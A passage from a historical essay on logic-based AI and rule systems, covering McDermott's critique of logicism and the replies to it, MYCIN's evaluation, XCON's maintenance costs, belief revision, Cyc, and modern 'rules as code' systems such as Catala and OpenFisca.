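Researchers already knew about combinatorial explosion. Robinson had designed resolution to avoid one form of it, and Green had seen QA3 run out of space. Lighthill's more damaging claim was that programs did well only where their designers had built in knowledge of the particular problem, so their successes weren't evidence for a general method. The arithmetic alone doesn't show this, because it applies to a program that tries every combination. Whether a program can find good reasons to skip nearly all of them depends on the problem. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

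Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik, at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, later came to much the same view of general methods. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), they recalled that researchers in the 1970s had compared many ways of searching, hoping to find an exceptionally powerful one, but never did. Programs began to solve difficult problems when designers gave them expert knowledge. Lighthill had counted built-in knowledge against the field, but Bobrow and Stefik thought it made the programs work.

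### Hayes's naive physics

Patrick Hayes, who with McCarthy had written the 1969 paper on the reasoning program, thought logicians had been working on examples that were too small. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978, he proposed that researchers use predicate logic to formalize everyday knowledge of the physical world, including liquids, shapes, supports and containers, in clusters of closely connected axioms.

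The size mattered because Hayes held that a symbol means a concept if, in every model of the whole formalization, it stands for something one would accept as an example of that concept. If the only axiom about `on` is that nothing is on itself, then `on` could just as well mean "heavier than". Each further axiom about weight, contact or falling rules out some unintended meanings, but a toy world has too few axioms to rule out enough of them.

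Hayes chose liquids as his own test case. A block remains the same block when someone moves it, but water divides and merges, so it is hard to say which water is which. Hayes described liquids using "histories", which are pieces of space and time, such as the surface of a table for as long as a spill covers it.

He wanted all this done before anyone wrote programs to use it. One could check the axioms by examining their models and consequences.

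### A former advocate changes his mind

McDermott had been on Hayes's side. McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, defended the method, named after the logician Alfred Tarski, of defining what a notation means by what its expressions stand for. He had also helped to invent a nonmonotonic logic. But by 1986, when Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, he had lost confidence in the approach, and the next year McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, attacked Hayes's project and the "logicist" position behind it. He set out that position roughly as follows:

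1. Intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge.
2. The program must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. Designers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program.
4. They therefore need a notation that has a meaning apart from any program, and Tarski's method is the only candidate for supplying one.
5. They can tell whether they have captured what people know by seeing whether the right conclusions follow by deduction.

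Part of the attraction of logic is that a program could combine facts written for no particular purpose to answer unexpected questions. McDermott's example was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. Nobody would write an axiom about that, but general facts about holes, bending wire and the size of keys might be enough to answer the question.

He objected to the last step. "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions," he wrote. With suitable axioms about liquids, one can deduce that soda will run out of a cup if someone tilts the cup far enough. But if one finds the cup empty, there are several possible explanations. Someone may have drunk the soda or knocked the cup over, or the cup may leak. People settle on a likely explanation, but it doesn't follow from the facts. He thought planning was similar, since people rarely prove that their plans will work.

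If he was right, the test in step 5 has little use. A set of axioms might imply everything it should and still not help with the inferences people make most often. Designers would have to write programs that made those inferences, which Hayes had wanted to postpone.

Some psychologists went further and doubted that people use logical rules even for deduction. Johnson-Laird (1985) argued in *Logical thinking* that people can reach valid conclusions by building a mental model of what they are told. For example, someone told that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the knife might picture the table and see that the fork is left of the knife, without applying a rule about "left of".

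### The ways out that McDermott considered

McDermott examined several replies that a logicist might make and rejected them all. McCarthy responded with *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* in October 1986, before the critique appeared in print.

A logicist might call deduction an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. This defense works if the idealization leaves out only minor things, but McDermott thought it left out most of reasoning. McCarthy accepted the defense but added that someone had to explain how a reasoner arrives at an idealization and keeps using it. He said that within a model of a situation, a planner does something very like proving that the plan will work, but that deciding the model fits the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. He made a similar concession about the soda cup, saying that deduction was essential there but not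 sufficient.

Another possible defense is that the axioms at least fix a vocabulary that programs could use for any kind of reasoning. But by McDermott's argument, axioms chosen for the deductions they allow may not suit programs that do something other than deduction.

A logicist might also add a metatheory, a second set of axioms about how to use the first. McDermott complained that there was nothing to say about this idea in general and too much to say about any particular case. He argued that a metatheory that could only choose among valid deductions would not supply the missing inferences, while writing one that could do anything at all was just programming. Bobrow and Stefik agreed that a useful metatheory would have to contain a great deal of knowledge, but they saw nothing wrong with programming, which can be principled too. They pointed out that deduction can check whether a step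 is sound but does not propose or rank steps.

Logic programming languages such as Prolog also supported the logicists' case, because they showed that computers could use deduction to perform useful tasks. But the fact that a Prolog program can sort a list is no evidence about how people explain an empty cup. McCarthy called the success of logic programming "a good clue" and agreed that it could not provide all the logic an intelligent program needs.

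That left nonmonotonic reasoning, on which McCarthy mainly based his optimism. He replied that the subject was less than ten years old and that his group had already found two new solutions to the problem of Fred and the gun. In an earlier draft, though, he discussed an example by Lifschitz that shows how hard the general problem is. Someone tries to put block A on block B, and then to put B on block C. A block with something on top of it cannot move, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the success of each action and $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ for something abnormal about it:

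$$\lnot ab_1 \rightarrow a_1 \qquad a_1 \rightarrow \lnot a_2 \qquad \lnot ab_2 \rightarrow a_2$$

The axioms have two minimal models. In the expected one, the first action succeeds and prevents the second. In the other, the first action fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The middle axiom is logically equivalent to "the two actions do not both succeed", so swapping the two actions throughout leaves the meaning of the axioms unchanged. Any method that considers only which models make the sentences true must therefore treat the actions alike. McCarthy concluded that one has to either pay attention to the direction of the arrow or write about causes explicitly. A faster prover would not have helped, because the problem was in what the axioms expressed.

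### Geometry before there were axioms

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, replies to the claim about interesting inferences. It argues that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, even if people make them another way. Someone who has never studied geometry can see through images and intuition that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, but this can also be deduced from the axioms of geometry. Similarly, recognizing that a program in the language ALGOL tests for prime numbers became a deduction once logicians had defined precisely what ALGOL programs mean. The note adds that each such advance took many years of slow work on foundations, and that everyday physics would too.

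This is a fair answer to the claim that thinking is not deduction, because a machine doesn't have to think as people do. It is less convincing as a forecast. A theorem about triangles needs no premise about whether somebody has moved the triangle, and the text of an ALGOL program doesn't change. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* itself describes how everyday physics differs. The reasoner has no clear boundary around what it is observing and lacks measurements, a precise theory and the ability to do the necessary calculations. McCarthy's example is finding the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof. If the fall takes three seconds, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ gives about 44 meters, but the reasoner needs common sense to choose the formula and decide when to start and stop the watch.

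McCarthy criticized Hayes as well. He thought that describing everything as pieces of space and time made most everyday reasoning needlessly cumbersome, and that an adequate framework would take years and "probably require a touch of genius". Still, he called logic "the only game in town". He wrote that to beat the logicists, somebody would have to find a much better method that wasn't logic in another form.

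### Choosing what to infer

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely accepted the critique but thought McDermott was wrong to despair. He argued that each inference is an action that may or may not be worth taking. From "the corridor is clear" a program can validly deduce "the corridor is clear or the moon is made of cheese", but that deduction isn't worth its time. The axioms alone can't determine which deductions are worthwhile, because that depends on what the reasoner wants and expects. Agents with the same beliefs can therefore differ in intelligence because their motivations differ.

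Doyle treated a default as a preference for making an assumption. A robot assumes that a corridor is clear because checking every corridor would take too long. Pascal similarly argued for believing in God by pointing to what one stands to gain. On Doyle's account, a program doesn't need the consistency test that makes default logic uncomputable. Doyle also kept the part of Hayes's plan that McDermott had given up, specifying a design before programming it. He wanted designers to specify preferences and plans as well as facts.

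David Israel, at SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), had distinguished logic from the revision of beliefs in 1980. According to Loui's *An Essay on Epistemological Foundations*, Israel complained that AI researchers misunderstood the rules for adopting and revising beliefs, and should learn from philosophers of science. Logic cannot replace such rules, because a contradiction does not show which belief to give up. In his 1987 reply, *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist, though one too reasonable to turn violently against his former side.

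### Knowledge that contradicts itself

Carl Hewitt, who had designed PLANNER, thought McDermott had missed the main problem. McDermott's six defenses concern what deduction leaves out. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued instead that large bodies of knowledge are inconsistent because they come from many people at different times. An organization uses many small "microtheories", each internally consistent, such as a spreadsheet of expected sales or a simulation of a circuit. One microtheory may imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California is safe on a certain day, and another that it isn't. If a company wants both a high profit and a large market share, one may imply that it should raise a price and another that it should not.

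Hewitt valued deduction within a microtheory, partly because anyone can check a proof at any time and place. He relied on debate and negotiation between microtheories. That describes how organizations settle disputes, but he gave no procedure that a program could follow to settle them.

In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to an essay by Nilsson, Birnbaum (1991) argued that inconsistency is a problem for the theory of meaning that Hayes relied on. An inconsistent set of sentences has no models. If symbols get their meaning from the models of the whole set, then one mistake in a large knowledge base makes all of it meaningless. McCarthy's answer, as Birnbaum understood it, was to add "unless something is abnormal" to every belief in every microtheory, combine them all, and minimize the abnormalities. Birnbaum objected that this would make the beliefs consistent, but we would no longer know what they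 mean. The Yale shooting problem had shown how hard it is to foresee the minimal models of even three or four sentences, and a real knowledge base would have many thousands.

Birnbaum also argued that designers cannot write knowledge down without considering its use. Green had found that QA3 could solve the Tower of Hanoi with some sets of axioms but not with others. Replacing the word "vehicle" throughout a knowledge base with "car or truck or bus" and so on would not change what follows about the world, but a program may need the general category to find a proof in a reasonable time. This point is about computation, and a logicist can accept it and still store knowledge as sentences. Birnbaum credited the logicists with drawing attention to what programs need to know. He recommended starting with rough knowledge and a rough program, then improving both together in rounds.

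### Robots that look instead of deducing

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to do without a stored description of the world. From 1986 he built robots on the principle that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look at its surroundings whenever it needs to know something. He thought AI researchers had been doing the hard part of their programs' work themselves. In one well-known puzzle, a program must work out that a hungry person can reach some bananas by standing on a chair. A designer who tells the program that people can stand on chairs has already recognized the chair and decided which of its properties matter.

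Brooks built control systems in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. In one of his early robots, the lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third steered it toward distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still avoided people while it explored.

Another robot, Herbert, collected soda cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the part that lined up the robot with the can. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and carried it off, although no plan had included that event. In that case, Shakey would have needed to correct its model and perhaps make a new plan.

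Brooks's approach avoids outdated premises because it uses hardly any. A delivery robot built this way could search the building room by room until it found Kim, even if Kim had moved last week. But a robot can sense only what is nearby and present, so this one couldn't infer that Kim is at a conference and that the parcel should wait until Monday. In 1991 the philosopher David Kirsh objected that many tasks, unlike Herbert's, require concepts and planning. Brooks's later commercial work suggests that both men were partly right. The first Roomba, a vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by a company he had helped to found, cleaned floors without a map. Later models build maps, which let them cover a house systematically and go to a particular room on request.

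### How the arguments have held up

Lighthill's 1973 arithmetic is still correct, but it was a poor guide to which problems computers could solve. Programs for propositional logic now routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because these problems have structure that lets the programs skip most combinations. They can still fail on much smaller problems that lack such structure. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second. Its win shows that a machine can match grandmasters' results without their know-how, though it doesn't refute Dreyfus's account of how grandmasters see the board.

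Language gives a better test of Dreyfus's main argument. Douglas Lenat, who led a project to write common sense down as facts and rules, had illustrated the difficulty of the task with two sentences: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." "It" refers to the dog, but would probably refer to the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it." Dreyfus thought that understanding this calls on our ability to imagine wanting things and getting closer to them, and that a system without a body or feelings would lack what it needs. Large language models now handle such sentences well. They learned to from text, without a body, which counts against that part of his argument. But nobody gave them a list of facts about dogs and windows, which supports his view that machines would not gain common sense from people writing it down. The models also come close to meeting McCarthy's challenge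 to find a different and better method, at least for the everyday knowledge he had in mind.

By 1992, Dreyfus had welcomed neural networks because they offered an answer to how intelligence could work without rules. A designer gives the network examples of situations with suitable responses, and the network adjusts its connections until it produces them. He wrote that the designer then "hopes" the network will extrapolate appropriately to new situations. He asked whether the early successes of neural networks would generalize any better than the toy worlds of the 1960s had. His objections to facts and rules don't answer that question. A network trained on examples of one society's gifts has no explicit rule that could become outdated, but if the custom changes after training, it may keep recommending gifts that have become insults.

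## Large rule bases in use, from the 1970s to today

While logicians and their critics argued over whether anyone could write common sense down, other researchers were building expert systems, programs that contain specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject, usually as if-then rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) described a "middle road" for building them, in which experts' knowledge is explicit but consists mostly of ready-made tactics. Programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large applications, and only researchers used them.

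### How MYCIN used its rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives this rule as an example:

- **If** the identity of the organism is not known with certainty,
- and its stain is gram-negative,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is aerobic,
- **then** there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

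The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that represents the strength of the evidence, so most of MYCIN's inferences were not strict deductions. Otherwise it worked backward from a question much as QA3 did. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish an identity and checked their conditions, which could mean looking up more rules or asking the doctor. If it could not establish whether a rule's conditions were true, it ignored that rule and tried others.

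The original program had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. The rules described a case using 65 "clinical parameters", such as the site of a culture or a patient's allergies. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that these parameters covered everything clinically relevant.

### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription in each case was the one the patient's own doctors had given.

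Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
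|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings in eighty, so it can fairly be said to have matched the specialists rather than beaten them. It did not succeed by overprescribing. The patients' own doctors, like MYCIN, covered every treatable pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

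The evaluators disagreed so much with one another that 65% is a better score than it looks. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

All ten patients had meningitis, and a person had written up each case before MYCIN processed it. The study therefore measured how good the rules were within the subject they covered, but could not show what would happen if a doctor used MYCIN on a patient with a different illness.

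### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, so the urgent treatment is to replace it.

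The advice is fine if the only question is which antibiotic kills the organism, but MYCIN had no way to represent why that question mattered. Its rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not with illness or death. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when they have reached their limits. A brittle system fails abruptly, often without warning, on cases just outside those it was designed for.

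McCarthy did not think the example proved MYCIN useless, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea too. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some had no objection if somebody kept its database up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case exceeded its limits.

Keeping MYCIN up to date meant adding words as well as rules. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program responded to the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response", which at least made the failure visible. Another of Shortliffe's examples is a rule that excludes five drugs, including vancomycin, when the patient has meningitis. The rule has a certainty of 1 and does not include the reason for the exclusion. In the 1990s, as resistance to penicillin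 spread, vancomycin combined with another antibiotic became a standard first treatment for suspected bacterial meningitis. MYCIN would still have excluded vancomycin with a certainty of 1, without showing the user that the rule was out of date.

Yu and colleagues counted the frequent addition of new rules among MYCIN's strengths. In one of their test cases, the best treatment had appeared only in recent journals, and the rules already included it. But these updates depended on a research group that kept reading the journals, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

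### XCON and the cost of keeping up

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, put an expert system into routine use. The company's customers chose from a large range of components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of logic-based AI) built a program called R1 to check and complete the orders and lay out the components in their cabinets. The company renamed it XCON.

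The program that Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, it had about 1,000 when the company's own staff took it over a year or so later, and then grew to 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. By September 1988 there were 10,129, according to the University of Auckland course notes *Configuring the Computer System*.

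The notes also translate into English one XCON rule that suggests why there was so much to change. The rule puts one type of disk drive into a cabinet. It has fourteen conditions, including one that excludes five computer models by name and another that excludes a type of cabinet. Whenever Digital brought out a new model, somebody had to decide whether it belonged on that list, and on any similar list in thousands of other rules.

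At 6,200 rules, a yearly turnover of one half is about 3,100 rules, or twelve every working day. The turnover rate is one of the few direct measurements of how fast a large knowledge base goes out of date, though a rough one, because people also change rules to correct mistakes or tidy up. But Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, quote a similar estimate from Digital, that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge itself changed each year. In terms of distribution shift, a new component is a new class, and a change in how existing components fit together is concept shift. If each rule independently has an even chance of changing within a year, a configuration that depends on ten rules has about one chance in a thousand that all ten are still current a year later.

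To maintain XCON, Digital mainly needed skilled people. Most members of the first maintenance group were engineers with no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system alone. The company later set up a training program with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Because no one person could keep track of all the products, it divided the rules into modules so that people could specialize. XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change, so Digital also developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole system in it. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

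XCON seems to have been worth the expense. It cost many millions of dollars, according to the Auckland notes, but Digital estimated that it saved around $40 million a year. The company could keep the rules current because it designed the products itself, and its staff could find out what had changed.

AT&T had the same problem with telephone switching equipment. Wright and colleagues report that some of its products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and the people writing the rules did not control the schedule. Their program, PROSE, kept product knowledge in one place, in a deliberately weak language with no "or" and no negation. These limits kept reasoning fast and allowed the system to detect many contradictions automatically. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so an order with five of one kind and three of the other is impossible. When a user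 withdrew a choice in the middle of a session, PROSE removed whatever depended on it and kept the rest.

### Recording what each belief rests on

To remove only the dependent conclusions, a program needs a record of where each one came from. Doyle published a general method for keeping such records in 1979, under the name truth maintenance. The system stores one or more justifications for each belief. A justification has two lists, one of beliefs that must be "in" (currently held) and one of beliefs that must be "out" (not currently held). For the delivery robot, the records might look like this:

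| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| Room 123 is reachable | Corridor B leads to room 123 | Corridor B is blocked |
| Deliver Kim's parcel to room 123 | Kim is in room 123; room 123 is reachable | (nothing) |

Nobody has reported a blockage, so the system holds both beliefs. If a report arrives, the system adds "corridor B is blocked" and withdraws "room 123 is reachable", along with the delivery that depends on it. If the system also has a justification for reaching the room through corridor C, it keeps both the belief and the delivery. When the blockage clears, the system restores the old conclusions without proving them again.

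Beliefs must not justify each other in a circle. The robot might infer that Kim is at work because the office light is on, and that the light is on because Kim is at work. If the robot first learned that the light was on from a camera report, and someone later withdraws that report, the two beliefs still justify each other. Doyle's system therefore accepts a belief only if its support leads back to something outside the circle.

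When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces both back to the assumptions behind them and drops one of those assumptions. Its records don't show which assumption is false, and they don't help if Kim moves and nobody tells the robot.

### Correcting a belief and recording a change

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of conditions that any reasonable change of belief should meet, usually called the AGM postulates after their initials. They let $K$ be a set of beliefs that contains everything that follows from it (an idealization, since no program could derive it all), and $K * p$ the result of revising $K$ to include a new sentence $p$. The basic postulates for revision amount to the following:

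1. $K * p$ contains everything that follows from it.
2. $K * p$ contains $p$.
3. $K * p$ contains nothing that does not follow from $K$ and $p$ together.
4. If $p$ is consistent with $K$, nothing is given up, and $K * p$ contains everything that follows from $K$ and $p$ together.
5. $K * p$ is consistent, unless $p$ contradicts itself.
6. Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

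Under two more postulates, if $q$ is consistent with $K * p$, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by $p$ and then simply adding $q$.

These conditions prevent the explosion that occurred when the designer of the robot's knowledge base added Kim's new room and a rule that nobody is in two rooms at once. But if the robot believes the rule and learns that Kim is in room 210, the conditions still allow it to give up either the rule or its belief that Kim is in room 123. To get the sensible result, the designer must also rank beliefs by how readily the robot should give them up.

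The postulates suit a world that stays the same while the reasoner learns more about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Mendelzon showed in 1991 that the postulates give wrong answers when the world itself has changed. They called belief change in the first case revision and in the second case update.

In the earlier storeroom example, suppose the robot knows that exactly one of the two doors, outer or inner, is locked. It then receives the sentence "the outer door is locked". A guard may have tried the handle and found the door locked, or may have just locked it.

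| Possibility before the message | If the guard found the outer door locked | If the guard locked the outer door |
|---|---|---|
| Outer locked, inner unlocked | Still possible | Outer locked, inner unlocked |
| Outer unlocked, inner locked | Ruled out | Both locked |
| **Conclusion about the inner door** | **Unlocked** | **Unknown** |

If the guard only tried the handle, the robot has learned which of the two possibilities was true, and the inner door must be unlocked. The fourth postulate requires this conclusion because the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs. But if the guard locked the outer door, the inner door did not change, so both may now be locked. A robot that applied the fourth postulate would still conclude that the inner door was unlocked, and would arrive there without a key.

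In an update, one takes each possible state $w$ of the old world separately and finds the states closest to it in which the new sentence is true:

$$\mathrm{Mod}(K \diamond p) = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \mathrm{Mod}(K)} \{\text{models of } p \text{ closest to } w\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Mod}(K)$ is the set of models of $K$, and $K \diamond p$ is the updated knowledge base. A revision, by contrast, selects the models of $p$ closest to the old set as a whole, so it can discard some of the old possibilities. An update also can't repair a contradictory knowledge base, because there are no models to start from. Deciding what counts as "closest" raises the same difficulty as the suitcase with two locks.

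The message about the door is the same in both cases, so the robot also has to be told how it came to be true. Maintainers of a rule base face the same choice, and the new rule alone does not show which case applies. If somebody edits an XCON rule because it was always wrong, earlier orders may need checking, but if the edit reflects a redesigned cabinet, those orders were right.

### Cyc: writing down what everyone knows

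Lenat, by contrast, thought expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to fall back on when a case did not fit their rules. In one of his examples, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given the details of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to acquire most of the rest by reading.

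The project first tried to keep all its assertions consistent, but this did not work. Ramanathan Guha, one of its leaders, developed contexts, which the project called microtheories. The assertion that there are no vampires belongs in a microtheory about the real world, and the assertion that Dracula is a vampire belongs in one about the novel. As with Hewitt's microtheories, two of them may contradict each other. A microtheory can also inherit assertions from more general ones, so nobody has to repeat basic facts about people in the one about Dracula.

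This was a practical version of McCarthy's $ist(c, p)$, and it dealt with part of the problem that axioms don't specify when they were true. In 1998 Lenat described twelve dimensions along which contexts differ, including time, place and culture. An assertion about who holds an office can be limited to the years when it was true. But people still have to choose the right context for each assertion and notice when a period has ended.

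In a 2025 essay on Cyc's history, Yuxi Liu put the project's totals after forty years at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labor was nearly six times Lenat's early estimate. Cyc never came to do most of its own learning, but it did have customers. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn doctors' research questions into database queries, intelligence analysts had a Cyc database about terrorist groups, and a tutoring program for schoolchildren used it to simulate a student for them to teach.

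Shortly before he died in 2023, Lenat published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with Gary Marcus. They claimed that Cyc could reason in real time in a language even more expressive than predicate logic, which the trade-off described by Levesque and Brachman seems to rule out. It did so by trying fast, specialized reasoning modules before general ones. They also argued that people can trust even long chains of Cyc's reasoning, because they can inspect every step and trace each premise to its source. They recommended combining this kind of reasoning with language models.

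Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. In 2015 Marcus himself, writing with Ernest Davis, pointed out that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Liu concluded that Cyc had failed to reach intellectual maturity and might never do so. Tracing a premise is useful only after somebody suspects that a conclusion is false, as with the dark lamp in the wiring example.

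Cyc had one advantage over XCON. Much of what Lenat's team wrote down, such as that people cannot be in two places at once, does not go out of date, whereas Digital had to keep replacing XCON's rules. The Cyc team's main expense was acquiring knowledge, but there was always more everyday knowledge to write down, and no test could show that the team had written enough.

### Where people make the rules true

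Rule systems now do much routine work in tax offices, benefits agencies and computer networks. They have the same formal limits as MYCIN and XCON, but their premises are more dependable, largely because many are true by human decision.

Access control is the clearest case. When a program tries to read a file stored with Amazon Web Services, the service refuses unless some policy allows the request, and an explicit refusal overrides any permission. Refusing by default is an application of the closed-world assumption, and it is safe here because a permission exists only if somebody has granted it. Reiter's traveler, by contrast, might wrongly conclude that there is no flight to Chicago because the flight is missing from the table. The vocabulary of the policies is small and the designers chose all of it, so a prover can determine, for example, whether any policy lets strangers read a file.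 By 2022 Amazon's provers were handling a billion such queries a day. They cannot establish whether a permission is still appropriate. If an employee changes jobs and nobody removes the old permission, the prover correctly reports that the employee has access.

Legislation is more complicated, but it has some of the same advantages. Tax rates are set by law, changes are public and usually have a starting date, and a taxpayer who thinks the program is wrong can appeal. In the "rules as code" movement, governments and researchers write legal rules as programs that anyone can run and inspect. OpenFisca, a French system that other countries have adopted, stores each rate and threshold with the dates when it applied, so a claim from 2019 is processed under the 2019 rules.

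Statutes typically state a general rule and put exceptions in later sections. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, argued in 2017 that default logic suits statutes better than ordinary logic. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko used this idea in Catala, a programming language they published in 2021. A programmer writes each exception next to the legal text it comes from and gives it priority over the general rule. If two exceptions of equal rank apply to the same case and conflict, the program reports an error instead of picking one. While translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala, the three developers found a bug in the government's calculator.

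Even correct rules can give wrong results when the facts about people are wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt looked for welfare overpayments by dividing a person's yearly income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half while earning nothing. The program counted A$1,000 of income for that person in every fortnight and could demand the benefits back. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The arithmetic was correct, but the method relied on people earning the same amount all year, which many people who need benefits for part of the year do not.

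Recent changes in American law show how much work it still takes to keep a rule base current. A budget act of July 2025 raised the standard deduction for a single taxpayer from $15,000 to $15,750 for all of 2025, including the six months already past. Without an update, a program that calculated the 2025 deduction correctly in June would get it wrong in August. The program needs to record both the date each rule takes effect and the date it became law, or nobody will be able to tell whether the June calculation was a mistake.

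The same act raised the upper age limit for work requirements in food assistance from 54 to 64. Each state runs that program on its own computer system, so each had to change its own code. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested in 2025 whether language models could write such code from policy documents, with mixed results. The act also gives states until January 2027, unless they obtain an extension, to start checking that many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month. The new age limit only requires changing a number, but the Medicaid rule requires facts that most states' eligibility systems never had to collect, such as how many hours a person worked last month and whether an illness counts as an exemption.

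## Degrees of belief in place of certain premises, from the 1980s on

A rule base either contains a premise or it doesn't, but people believe some things more firmly than others. A program could represent these differences by attaching a probability to each sentence. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes agreed that programs would eventually need to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they gave two reasons against attaching a probability to every sentence.

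One problem was that nobody knew how to assign probabilities to sentences with "for all" or "there exists" in a way that matches people's convictions. Suppose the delivery robot's rule that a clear corridor makes a room reachable holds for 95 of a building's 100 corridors. The rule is about every corridor, so anyone who knows of an exception knows the rule is false and should give it a probability of 0, even though 0.95 seems natural.

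Their other reason was that people don't ordinarily have the information to assign the numbers. A full description of $n$ statements needs a probability for every combination of true and false, which takes $2^n - 1$ numbers because the probabilities must sum to 1. For thirty statements, that is more than a billion.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN's designers wanted numbers without this burden. The certainty factor on a rule measures how much the evidence changes one's belief in the conclusion, not how strong the belief is afterward. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains the arithmetic with a story about a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbors phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr. Watson likes practical jokes, and Mrs. Gibbons is more reliable. The rules are:

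- If Watson calls, the alarm is ringing (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, there is a burglary (0.99).

Two positive factors $x$ and $y$ for the same conclusion combine to $x + y - xy$, so the two calls together give 0.95 for the alarm. Factors multiply along a chain of rules, which gives 0.94 for a burglary.

Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and he turns on the radio. Heckerman adds a rule from a newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and one from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). If the radio reports an earthquake, Holmes should worry less about burglars, because the earthquake explains the ringing. But by the same arithmetic as before, the factor for a burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99. Without any calls, the newscast would still give 0.94.

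A designer might add a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary. But that rule would also lower the belief in a burglary when the alarm was silent, even though an earthquake is irrelevant in that case. To get every case right, the designer has to write a separate rule for each combination of observations.

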